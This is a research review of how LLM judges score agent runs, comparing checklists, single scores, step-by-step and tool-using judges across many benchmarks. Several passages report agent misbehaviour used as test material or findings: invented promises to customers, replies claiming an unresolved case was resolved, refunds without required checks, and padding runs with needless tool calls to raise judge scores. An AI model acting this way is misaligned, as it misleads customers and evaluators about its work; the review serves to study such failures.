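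The number of steps an agent needs per completed subgoal is a safer measure of efficiency, because it requires only the target and completion labels. Sol needed 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9 and Minimax M3 needed 21.2.

### Checking how the agent worked

Judges can do much better on questions about the middle of a run when the questions are more specific. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 842 tasks built from agent skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of work. Each task has two checklists of yes/no items, one on the files the agent produced (completion items) and one on how it worked (process items). For example, one process item in a task about the world's nickel supply requires the agent to check its generated files before delivering them.

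To write the items, the researchers had an agent do each task once with the skill and once without it. Another agent compared the two runs and drafted items from the differences. Two experts then split these into single requirements, removed superficial ones and gave each remaining one a clear condition for passing.

Li and colleagues compared verdicts from a GPT-5.5 judge with human verdicts on 941 items from Claude Opus 4.8's runs on 50 tasks. The judge graded every item twice. Its verdicts differed from the human ones on 3.6% of items in one pass (kappa 0.901) and 3.4% in the other (kappa 0.905), about as often as the two passes differed from each other (3.3%).

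These figures combine completion and process items, so they can't show whether the judge graded both equally well. Li and colleagues separate the two only for strict scores, which require the agent to meet every item for a task to count. They also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the same runs.

| Strict score for Claude Opus 4.8 | People | GPT-5.5, two runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
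| Completion items, without the skill | 28% | 28%, 30% | 12% |
| Completion items, with the skill | 54% | 52%, 56% | 30% |
| Process items, with the skill | 20% | 26%, 20% | 8% |

GPT-5.5's process scores differed from the human score by at most six percentage points, or three tasks out of 50. This suggests that it judged process about as well as completion, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a strict score. The evidence comes from a single agent, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the human graders could see the judge's verdicts.

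Sonnet 5.5 was far stricter than people on both kinds of item. The difference was much smaller in the average share of items met, where Opus 4.8's process score fell from 86.3% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 80.1% with Sonnet. A few extra rejections can greatly lower a strict score. Both judges ranked three agents in the same order, so changing the judge may not change how agents rank, even when it changes their scores.

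GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because Li and colleagues also used it to draft the items. A model could apply criteria more reliably when it drafted them itself, even if experts then edited them. The high agreement shows that a judge can be reliable about specific process requirements, but another strong model may need testing and adjustment before doing the same job.

### Finding errors in a trace

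Another way to evaluate the middle of a run is to look for mistakes. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* does this with part of TRAIL, a collection of agent traces in which experts marked the errors. The test set has 59 traces, with 281 marked errors, from a research agent that searches the web and reads files.

The researchers used six judges, all running Claude Sonnet 4 but with different instructions, to cover logical consistency, efficiency, plan quality, plan adherence, tool choice and tool calls. Together the judges found 267 of the errors (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). TRAIL's own judge, a single model looking for every kind of error, found 55% and located 49%. The six judges found all 129 of the most serious errors but missed 11 of the 57 minor ones.

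Specialised instructions probably helped, but using six judges also gave six chances to mention each error. Three people then read the judges' output to decide whether it identified each known error. They did not label the traces independently, and knowing what to look for could have made them too generous in counting errors as identified.

A bigger problem is that the study does not measure how often the judges criticised steps that were fine. It reports precision, from 37% for plan quality to 88% for tool calling, but apparently only among the 281 known errors. The tool-calling judge, for example, found 124 of the 128 errors in its category and had an accuracy of 92.5%, which matches the other published figures only if the calculation is limited to those 281 errors. In that case, a "false alarm" is a real error that belongs to a different category. A judge that criticised nearly every step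 could also find 95% of the errors, so that figure doesn't show that an evaluator could trust a judge's complaints.

Detecting an error was also easier than locating its source. The tool-calling judge detected 97% of the errors in its category but located only 41%. The plan-adherence judge detected 89% and located 86%. The plan-adherence judge is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know which step went wrong, even though it detected a slightly smaller share of errors.

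The judges also rated each trace. On a three-level scale, the plan-adherence judge gave the same rating as a person on 86% of the traces, but the efficiency judge did so on only 36%. The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six across repeated runs, and the researchers suspect that it lowered its ratings for errors that had little to do with efficiency.

Plan adherence is in one respect easier to judge than efficiency, because the judge can compare the agent's actions with the plan in the trace. To judge efficiency, it has to come up with a better way of doing the task. But the task and instructions also matter. On 17 traces from a commercial data-analysis agent, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports 88% agreement on efficiency and 76% on logical consistency. The set is very small, but it shows that agreement on efficiency isn't always poor.

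### What counts as a good step

Even benchmarks that label individual steps use different criteria. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 8,509 labelled actions from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Its labels distinguish steps that advance the task, neutral steps, and steps that are wrong or counterproductive. A sensible search that finds nothing could be labelled neutral under this scheme, whereas a yes/no progress label would group it with serious mistakes.

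*ToolPRMBench* (2026) instead tests whether a model can tell a correct tool call from an incorrect one, given the user's request and the preceding steps. The benchmark evaluates process reward models, which score an agent's individual steps, often to provide feedback for training. A correct call need not advance the task. For example, an agent may be right to look up a customer who turns out not to be in the database.

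Measured agreement also depends on which steps are labelled. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has human labels for the success of a desktop run and the quality of steps within it. According to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), those step labels cover key good and bad actions. These may well be easier to judge than the routine clicks between them, many of which are neither clearly helpful nor clearly wrong. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* also uses a benchmark with labels for every step, across 177 applications. A judge could score higher on the key actions than on a complete set of steps without being any better at judging progress.

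Despite these differences, judges were most reliable when the question described something they could look for in the record, such as a new slide, a loop of repeated actions, a check before delivery or an action that departed from a written plan. They were less reliable when they had to compare the run with possibilities outside the record, such as what the agent could still do (feasibility) or how else it could have done the task (efficiency).

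Progress can belong to either group, depending on how the evaluator defines it. Whether opening the "server" folder helped depends partly on what the agent does next, but the next screenshot shows whether the folder is open. An evaluator could therefore make the open folder a milestone and get a more reliable verdict. But an agent that saved the workbook directly to the folder would fail the milestone despite doing exactly what the user wanted.

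## One overall progress score compared with a list of yes/no checks

To rate a run's progress from 0 to 10, a judge has to decide which parts of the task matter, how much each is worth and how to score a part it cannot see. Whoever writes a checklist makes most of these decisions before the judge reads anything. If the same judge grades more reliably with a checklist, some of the noise in progress scores comes from the question's format.

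Most studies change the judge, or the material it reads, along with the scoring format. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of format, because the same model grades the same logs in each format.

### From the instruction to a score

Qin and colleagues use SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tool-using tasks. Each task has an instruction and an official verifier that passes or fails the finished work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist for each task from the instruction and the verifier. It has no access to runs, results or reference solutions, so it cannot fit the checklist items to what agents did.

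People write the rules for the items instead of the items. Each item must make sense on its own, apply to any valid way of doing the task and quote the part of the instruction it comes from. A program rejects an item if the quotation is not in the instruction or if the item cites a test that does not exist. The finished checklists have 713 items in total, 4 to 15 per task. The verifier already tests 82.3% of them, and only 2.8% depend on judgment that a program could not supply.

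A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of a run and labels each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, so an agent's statement that it saved a file is not enough. ABSTAIN means that the log doesn't show whether the agent met the item. The score is the share of decided items that the agent met:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of YES}}{\text{number of YES} + \text{number of NO}}$$

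If the judge marks six items YES and two NO and abstains on one, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

Once the judge has labelled every item, a script can add the verifier's official result. If the run passed, the script changes every item that an existing test covers to YES and adds a YES for the task as a whole. If the run failed, the script adds a NO for the task as a whole and leaves the other items alone, because a failure doesn't show which requirement the agent missed.

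In one SkillsBench task, sales-pivot-analysis, three runs all failed the verifier. The log of the best run supports all nine checklist items, so it scores 9/9 from the log alone. But the verifier rejected the saved file, which adds a tenth item marked NO and lowers the score to 9/10. The other two runs met three and five items, so they score 3/10 and 5/10.

When the official result counts as one more item, the points a run loses for failing depend on the checklist's length. A failed run that meets all three items of a short checklist scores 3/4, so it loses 25 points, whereas with nine items it would lose 10. Scores that include the official result are therefore not quite comparable between tasks.

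### One judge, several formats

To compare formats, Qin and colleagues test the version of the score without the official result against a single score from 0 to 10, a generic checklist with the same five questions for every task, and TICK, an earlier method in which a model writes yes/no questions from the instruction. All four use the same judge, which never sees the official result.

The first column of the table measures how well each method separates runs that passed the verifier from runs that failed. The other two compare the methods with human judgments.

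| Method | AUC against the official result | Agreement with human preferences | Correlation with human progress ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific checklist | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.382 |
| One score from 0 to 10 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.218 |
| TICK | 0.598 | 0.691 | 0.162 |
| Five generic questions | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.132 |

None of the methods separates passing and failing runs well. An AUC of 0.689 means a failed run scores higher than a passing one in about three comparisons out of ten, counting ties as half. The checklist leads the single score by 0.070 in the table, but the paired estimate is 0.056, presumably because the methods could not all score the same runs. The 95% interval for the paired difference is −0.002 to 0.118, which favours the checklist but is not conclusive.

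Five generic questions did worse than a single score on all three measures, though only barely on AUC. Splitting a judgment into parts evidently doesn't help if the parts aren't specific to the task.

The checklist's modest lead in AUC may come from information about the verifier rather than from the yes/no format. The model that wrote the checklist had access to the verifier, and AUC measures agreement with that verifier. The checklist therefore gives its judge information about what the official tests check, which the 0-to-10 judge doesn't receive. Qin and colleagues describe the comparison as one with equal information because every method uses the same log, but this leaves out the information in the checklist. TICK also uses task-specific yes/no questions but generates them without the verifier, and its AUC is no better than that of the single score. A fairer test would give the judge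 the full checklist and then have it assign a score from 0 to 10.

The comparison with people partly avoids this problem. Five annotators, who did not know the official results, read 96 runs of 12 tasks. They rated the progress of each run and compared runs of the same task before they saw a checklist. The checklist matched their preferences in 73.0% of comparisons, against 69.1% for TICK, 61.3% for the single score and 50% for guessing. TICK's result suggests that yes/no questions may help here even when their author hasn't seen the verifier.

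These figures are also uncertain. The comparison leaves out pairs that a method scores as a tie, so each percentage covers a different set of pairs. The correlations with progress ratings have wide intervals, from 0.114 to 0.628 for the checklist and from 0.067 to 0.390 for the single score. With only 12 tasks, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

People also find it hard to give a single score. The annotators agreed only moderately about overall progress (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.466), so no judge could match all of them closely. Their alpha on individual checklist items was 1.00, but only 12 items had two ratings, and two people who normally agree on 78% of items would agree on all 12 about one time in twenty. The result fits the idea that single requirements are easier to judge, but the sample is much too small to show how much easier. However, people can agree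 well about progress when they have detailed rules for it, as the annotators of *OSWorld-Pro* did.

### When the log doesn't show the answer

The annotators gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs 7.88. Failed runs often looked nearly finished in the logs, even to a careful reader, because the mistake was in a file that the log did not show. This may also explain why adding the official result to the checklist score lowered its agreement with human preferences from 73.0% to 65.6%, since the score then included failures that the annotators could not see.

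Abstention is meant for such cases, but leaving items out can inflate the score. An agent that shows evidence for two of eight items and none for the rest can score 1. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items the judge could decide, and the score is hard to interpret without it. A second measure, which counts a run as perfect if no item is marked NO, has the same weakness. It matched the official result on only 66.4% of runs.

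Counting every ABSTAIN as NO would avoid rewarding an agent for missing evidence, but would penalise one that did the work without showing it. When Qin and colleagues tried this with the version that includes the official result, the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. They still kept abstention, because missing evidence doesn't show that the agent failed.

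Part of the larger gap between passing and failing runs is also an artefact, so a larger gap doesn't mean the items are more accurate. The script has already changed most items in passing runs to YES, so the remaining abstentions are mainly in failing runs. Counting them as NO lowers the scores of failing runs and barely changes those of passing runs.

How much the score adds depends on how much information the log contains. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qin and colleagues took one passing and one failing run of each task and could compare 69 pairs. The passing run scored higher in 40 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 27. In one failing run, the agent had to publish a small software package. The package had the right name, version, import and function, but the agent never built a distributable file or started the server. The run met four of six items and scored 0.67, which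 describes it much better than a zero would.

The results were much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in existing software. The two runs tied in 58 of 74 pairs, and the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In one pair, both runs met all three items taken from the bug report, and only the hidden tests showed that one repair did not work. The checklists were also shorter, averaging 3.4 items per task compared with 8.2 on SkillsBench, which makes ties more likely.

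### Checking items one at a time, together or at every step

A judge can consider each yes/no item separately, consider the whole list at once, or look for completed items after every step. Three benchmarks with human labels use these different arrangements.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for checklists than Qin and colleagues do. The benchmark has 200 long web tasks, such as comparing travel insurance or finding ten knee surgeons, with 1,225 yes/no items in total. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, considers one item per request. Each request contains a requirement, instructions for verifying it, and all of the agent's actions and screenshots. The judge must ignore the task's other requirements.

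They compared this checklist judge with human judgments on about 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and did the same for an earlier benchmark's judge that gives each run a single pass/fail verdict. Agreement with people on whole-task success (kappa) was 0.849 for the checklist judge, when a run counted as a success only if the judge marked every item as met, and 0.508 for the single-verdict judge.

The published rates imply that the single-verdict judge rejected 21 of 69 successful runs and passed 9 of 52 failures. The checklist judge rejected 2 of 66 successful runs and passed 7 of 55 failures. Almost all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer successful runs. A plausible explanation is that the task instructions average 272 words, and a judge that reads the whole instruction at once can easily find something that seems to be missing.

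The comparison still favours the checklist because people used the same list to grade the runs item by item, which shaped their idea of success. The number of successes also differs between the two comparisons, which suggests that the human labels were slightly different. The paper doesn't name the model behind the single verdict, so some of the difference could come from the judge model rather than the format.

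*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design. The benchmark has 133 tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps that share one fictional user's data. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the whole run and returns a verdict on the task and on each item in a single response. Four annotators graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge agreed with them on 89% of task verdicts (kappa 0.77) and 86% of items (kappa 0.69).

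On the phone tasks, the single yes/no verdict on the whole task was at least as reliable as the verdicts on individual items. This judge may have done better than the single-verdict judge for the web tasks because it had the full list when it gave its verdict, or because the phone tasks were shorter. Either way, an outcome judgment can cover several requirements without becoming less reliable.

They also tried a per-step judge, which looks at one screenshot at a time along with the agent's action and reasoning. An item counts as met if the judge marks it at any step. Agreement with people fell to a kappa of 0.61 for tasks and 0.51 for items. The average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people, and the per-step judge wrongly credited 188 items, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge. People marked about a third of the 1,094 items as unmet, so the per-step judge credited roughly half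 of these and the whole-run judge just over a fifth.

The rule for combining the steps makes such errors likely. Suppose the judge wrongly credits an unmet item on 1% of screenshots, and the errors are independent. Over a run of 34 steps, about the average for this agent, the chance of at least one false YES is $1 - 0.99^{34}$, or 29%. Real errors are not independent, but a single false YES is still permanent. The rule also keeps the credit for an item even if the agent later undoes the work.

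The whole-run judge was somewhat more reliable on concrete items. It made no errors on 27 items about taps and selections, but was wrong on 11.5% of those about opening an app, 15.1% of those about reporting an answer and 15.6% of a mixed group of items about meaning. Twenty-seven items are too few to support Jang and colleagues' description of the judge as perfectly reliable on taps, because a judge with a 10% error rate would get all 27 right about 6% of the time. The differences among the larger groups are small enough to be due to chance.

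The highest agreement comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which is built on the same simulated apps. *iPrefBench* tests whether an agent can handle requests that leave out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can infer the restaurant from the user's history, but has to ask about the time and the number of people. Some items check whether the agent made a reservation at all, and others whether it chose the right details.

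Claude Sonnet 5 judges each item separately, with access to a hidden profile of the user and the intended details. On 100 runs, its judgments matched people's on 95.7% of items (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of task verdicts (kappa 0.94). The hidden information probably helps a lot, because without it the judge could not check whether a table for four was correct. But the judge is also newer than the one in *iOSWorld*, and the checklists are shorter, with about five items per task instead of eight.

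| Study and judge | Agreement on items | Agreement on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, *Odysseys*, one request per item | 92.3% (kappa 0.79) | 92.6% (kappa 0.85) |
| Jang and colleagues, *Odysseys*, single verdict | – | 75.2% (kappa 0.51) |
| Jang and colleagues, *iOSWorld*, whole run | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 89% (kappa 0.77) |
| Jang and colleagues, *iOSWorld*, step by step | 81% (kappa 0.51) | 80% (kappa 0.61) |
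| Ning and colleagues, items judged separately | 95.7% (kappa 0.89) | 97.0% (kappa 0.94) |

A judge can make errors on individual items and still give reliable task verdicts. If the errors in the last row were independent, the judge would get all five items right on only about 80% of runs, but its task verdicts agreed with people far more often than that. When an agent has already failed one item, a wrong verdict on another doesn't change the task result. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult runs.

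Separate items also show what kind of progress an agent made. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the items about actions and 69.4% of the items about the user's preferences, and it fully completed 47.7% of tasks. A single score of 7 could mean that the agent booked the wrong restaurant, or that it found the right one but never finished the booking.

### Noise that a checklist leaves

A fixed checklist makes one judge fairly consistent with itself. When Qin and colleagues had a judge score 116 runs three times, agreement across the repeats (alpha) was 0.905, and it was 0.937 on a second sample. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5.4-mini, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.615. Both judges had the same checklist items and logs, so the difference came from how they applied the checklist. Some of it may come from abstentions, since a judge that abstains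 on more items divides its total by a smaller number.

The correlation between the two judges' scores rose to 0.916 when the official result was included. This is weak evidence about the judges, because both sets of scores then contain the same pass or fail result.

The choice of judge mattered in *iOSWorld* too. Six models graded the same 128 runs, and their agreement with people on task success ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.79. GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa even though it is the larger version of the benchmark's own judge, so a larger model is not necessarily a better judge. It rejected 27 successful runs and passed only one failed run.

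Judges can also answer a precise question without checking the evidence closely. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked YES and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its label to NO for 73.5% of them and to ABSTAIN for 4.6%, but kept YES for 21.9%. Most of its verdicts therefore depend on the evidence, but a substantial minority seem to depend on whether the log looks right overall.

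A more precise score also picks up variation between runs of the same agent. Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs in which an agent did the same task with and without a written skill. Both runs failed in 879 pairs. The score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Qin and colleagues present these differences as effects of the skill that pass/fail results hide.

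Some of them may be, but two ordinary attempts at the same task would also produce nearly equal numbers of gains and losses. The threshold of 0.10 is well above the score's test-retest noise of 0.037, but that figure appears to describe repeated scoring of the same run, not repeated runs by the same agent. Pairs of runs without the skill would show how much the score varies under the same conditions.

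### Who writes the checklist

When a judge and human graders agree on checklist items, they apply the list in the same way, but the list itself may still be flawed. If an item asks for something the software cannot do, both will mark it as failed, and every agent will lose the same point.

Such items are a risk when a model writes the list. For *iOSWorld*, a coding agent drafted both tasks and items after reading the apps' source code. People then carried out every task by hand and had to correct 44 of the 175 candidates. Some items referred to states that the app could never reach. Coding agents also drafted the items in *iPrefBench*. Eight reviewers revised them, two others carried out the tasks in the simulator, and 130 of the original 188 tasks remained.

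Qin and colleagues use a program to check checklist items. It catches false quotations and references to missing tests, but it cannot detect when an important requirement is missing. Relying on this program makes their method much cheaper but also riskier. The verifier supplies most of the items, so the checklist's quality depends heavily on the verifier's. They report targeted human review only for the tasks in their human study and for items that a later analysis flagged.

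An item can also be correct but too coarse. One task in *Odysseys* asks the agent to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, and one item requires a game date for every stadium. An agent that finds 29 dates scores zero on that item, the same as one that finds none. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on every task that involved visiting 10 to 30 places because they got stuck in the first phase. Even if the judge applied every item correctly, the scores don't show how far the agents got.

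Only one of these studies, *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), compares expert-written criteria with model-written ones. Three judges graded 92 runs in which agents turned a visual design into a working website. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a model and 0.60 with four written by experienced front-end engineers. The engineers tied their criteria to events that a judge could find in the log, such as the agent creating a file of colours and fonts before building the components.

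Gupta and Chandwani conclude that expert-written criteria make judges more reliable, but the experts' list was also shorter, with four criteria instead of eight. Judges may have agreed more because the four criteria overlapped less. The improvement came almost entirely from pairs of judges that included Gemini, while agreement between Claude and GPT only rose from 0.63 to 0.64. The judges scored each criterion from 1 to 5, so the study doesn't test the yes/no format.

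The wording of each criterion mattered at least as much as whether an expert or a model wrote it. Among the four expert criteria, agreement was highest on whether the agent verified its build (0.67) and lowest on the quality of the component structure (0.34). Both experts and models can write vague criteria or specific ones, such as a criterion that names a file.

Higher agreement between judges also did not bring their scores close to a human expert's. On individual runs, the kappa between the judges and the expert was 0.06 for the process scores and 0.08 for the scores of the finished websites. The expert was rating the website, so the poor agreement about the process is not surprising. The poor agreement about the website is more serious, although it rests on one person's ratings. The judges and the expert did agree that one of the three agent systems was worse than the other two, so the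 judges' scores were more useful for comparing systems than for assessing individual runs.

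## Experiments with planted faults and with what the judge can see

Human labels are an imperfect standard, partly because people often read the same incomplete logs as the judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting one fault in a run they know is correct, then checking whether the judge flags the faulty run and passes the original.

### Recall is not detection

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies this design to a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order is eligible. It then has to either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply to the customer. Like a real payment system, the refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so the agent can skip a required step and still end with the right refund.

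A fixed script handles each case correctly. A program plants a fault by changing one step of the script's run and replaying the actions in a fresh copy of the environment, which produces the tool results. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

Two of the judges use the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and is prompted not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. The other reads the whole run and must check every step against the procedure.

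The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the clean ones. Recall can't show whether the judge reacted to the fault or would have flagged the same run without it. To find out, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flags faulty run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is defined the same way for the clean original. This paired discrimination is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no original, and 0 for a judge that flags faulty runs and originals equally often.

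The reply-only judge scored +0.16. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate from its recall would give 0.28, but that is too high because many of the faults are in refund cases, where this judge also flagged correct runs more often.

A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a recall of 99% when it checked every step, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination was −0.01. Its F1 was still 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply-only judge, because a judge that flags everything scores well on F1 when three quarters of the runs are faulty. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it seems to have detected many of the faults even though its yes/no verdict did not separate faulty runs from clean ones.

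The 14B judge that checked every step did far better, with a recall of 86%, a paired discrimination of +0.83 and no false alarms on 100 clean runs. That is too few clean runs to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong if one run in twenty were faulty.

### Faults outside the judge's view

The table gives the share of faulty runs that each 14B judge flagged, with the paired discrimination in parentheses. The end state covers only the refund or the handover to a person, not the wording of the reply.

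| Planted fault | Reply changes | End state wrong | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | In half the runs | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | Yes | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
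| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | No | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge reads the same text for the faulty run and the original, and no model could tell them apart. Its recall on these faults reflects only which kinds of cases it tends to flag, whether or not they contain a fault. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly refused a refund because the return was late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

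This judge flagged 84% of the runs that ended in the wrong state, but that figure also overstates its ability. Its paired discrimination was only +0.39, all of it from runs that stopped early. In 75 other runs, the agent refunded too much money, which the judge could not detect from the reply. Judges may be fairly reliable about whether a task is done, but only if they can see the result. A judge that reads the steps can be much safer than an outcome judge that reads only the agent's closing message.

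The 75 replies are somewhat artificial, because they still give the authorised amount. When Mohammadi had a real model act as the agent, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had actually refunded. But an honest reply would probably not have helped the judge much, because the request doesn't include the authorised amount.

The step-checking judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though the procedure in its prompt allows the reply to assert only what the tool results support. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, according to a keyword count, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted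 it.

The result depends heavily on wording. The program that plants the faults uses four invented sentences, and the judge flagged the one about a voucher in 8 of 8 runs but the other three in 1 of 42. A majority vote over three samples tripled the time and did not help, because most of the misses recurred in every sample.

Mohammadi counts a run with an invented promise as having the right outcome, but a customer who was promised a courier that never comes would disagree. Even a judge that sees everything may need a separate instruction to compare each claim in the reply with the tool results. *trajectory-judge* does not test such a check, and the check might miss some false claims, because when Qin and colleagues falsified the evidence, their checklist judge kept some of its YES verdicts.

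A simple program with eight rules made up for some of these weaknesses. It caught every instance of four faults with no false alarms on the clean runs, but it missed the repeated lookups and the invented promises because no rule covered them. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the script's exact order of steps. That rule caught all 50 repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had handed over the case more than once.

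### Separating the view from the instruction

The two 14B judges differ in both what they read and what they have to do, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations, and published the predictions before running the tests.

| The judge reads | The judge assesses | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
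|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Every step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Whole run | The reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Whole run | Every step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Whether the judge saw the agent's steps mattered more than which instruction it was given. Without the steps, it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged under either instruction. With them, it detected most of these faults even when the prompt asked only about the reply. It flagged every refund that was unauthorised or lacked an eligibility check, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. An evaluator interested only in the result might not mind the missed lookups, since they did not change it, but anyone measuring how well the agent worked would need the instruction to check every step.

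Showing the judge the steps made no measurable difference for faults that change the reply. The instruction didn't clearly help with invented promises either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the prompt caused the misses.

The new test also used a later version of the software that runs the model. The model, the prompts and the temperature of zero stayed the same, but the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, while the step-checking judge changed only 8. A judge that lacks the evidence it needs may be guessing, and its guesses can change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

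### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults have exact labels, but they may be easier to detect than real ones. Each faulty run contains a single error, and all the runs come from one support desk. The judges are small models that run on a workstation, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well current frontier models would do. The result for identical replies, however, holds for any judge that reads only the request and the reply.

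Mohammadi also collected 60 runs in which the 14B model acted as the agent. The rules and a check of the end state flagged 13 of them, all for stopping early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. A planted early stop ends with a promise to get back to the customer, which is easy to recognise, whereas the 7 real ones the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved.

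The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. All 4 repeated a call, which the program cannot detect as a fault, so they may not be false alarms. With so few faulty runs, it isn't clear which judge was better overall. But the step-checking judge's large advantage on planted faults evidently depends on the mix of faults, and real agents may rarely make the faults it detects best.

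### Do judges prefer longer runs?

Planted changes can also test whether a judge rewards length, as judges of text answers often do. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide an answer's appeal into the amount of information it contains, which depends on length, and qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage a correct agent run, such as changing an argument, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, removing a step or ending the run halfway. The judge compares the damaged run with the original in both orders and should prefer the original. One of the nine repeats steps unnecessarily, so a judge that favours longer runs will choose the damaged one.

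KC reports results only for text, so the trajectory tests are still just a design. A 7B Qwen model preferred a padded text answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%), with only ten original answers per language. Some of the trajectory labels may also be wrong, because removing a reasoning step does not necessarily make a run worse.

There is some evidence of a similar bias when judges score agent runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) finds that judges can treat more tool use as more helpful even when the calls are irrelevant, so an agent could raise its score by making unnecessary calls. When a user changes the request partway through, weak judges often reward the agent for completing the original plan. Both errors matter especially for progress scores, because they credit activity that doesn't bring the agent closer to what the user wants.

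Long runs are also harder to judge. In the same study, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compared two whole runs, probably because they had twice as much to read. However, the GPT-5.6 judges in *OSWorld-Pro* identified completed milestones well in runs averaging 55 steps, so the limit is not fixed.

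### Judges that can open the files

A judge with tools can look for evidence that the trajectory leaves out. You et al. describe such a judge as working in a loop, where it chooses a check, observes the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next check or reach a verdict.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 55 small AI programming tasks with 365 requirements. Each requirement is a milestone, such as loading the data correctly, and later ones can depend on earlier ones. Three experts graded the work of three coding agents, then debated their disagreements until they reached consensus.

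The table shows how often each grader agreed with that consensus when the judges had no record of the agents' steps. The first row is calculated from the share of requirements the experts marked as met.

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not met" | 78% | 55% | 57% |
| Judge without tools | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Judge with tools | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| One expert, average of three | 89% | 85% | 86% |

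For OpenHands, the judge without tools was barely better than always answering "not met". The judge with tools did about as well as a single expert. Zhuge and colleagues rank it above a single expert, but one of the three experts was much less accurate than the others, which lowers the experts' average. The other two agreed with the consensus more often than the judge did for MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot, and slightly less often for OpenHands, though they had an advantage because they helped form the consensus.

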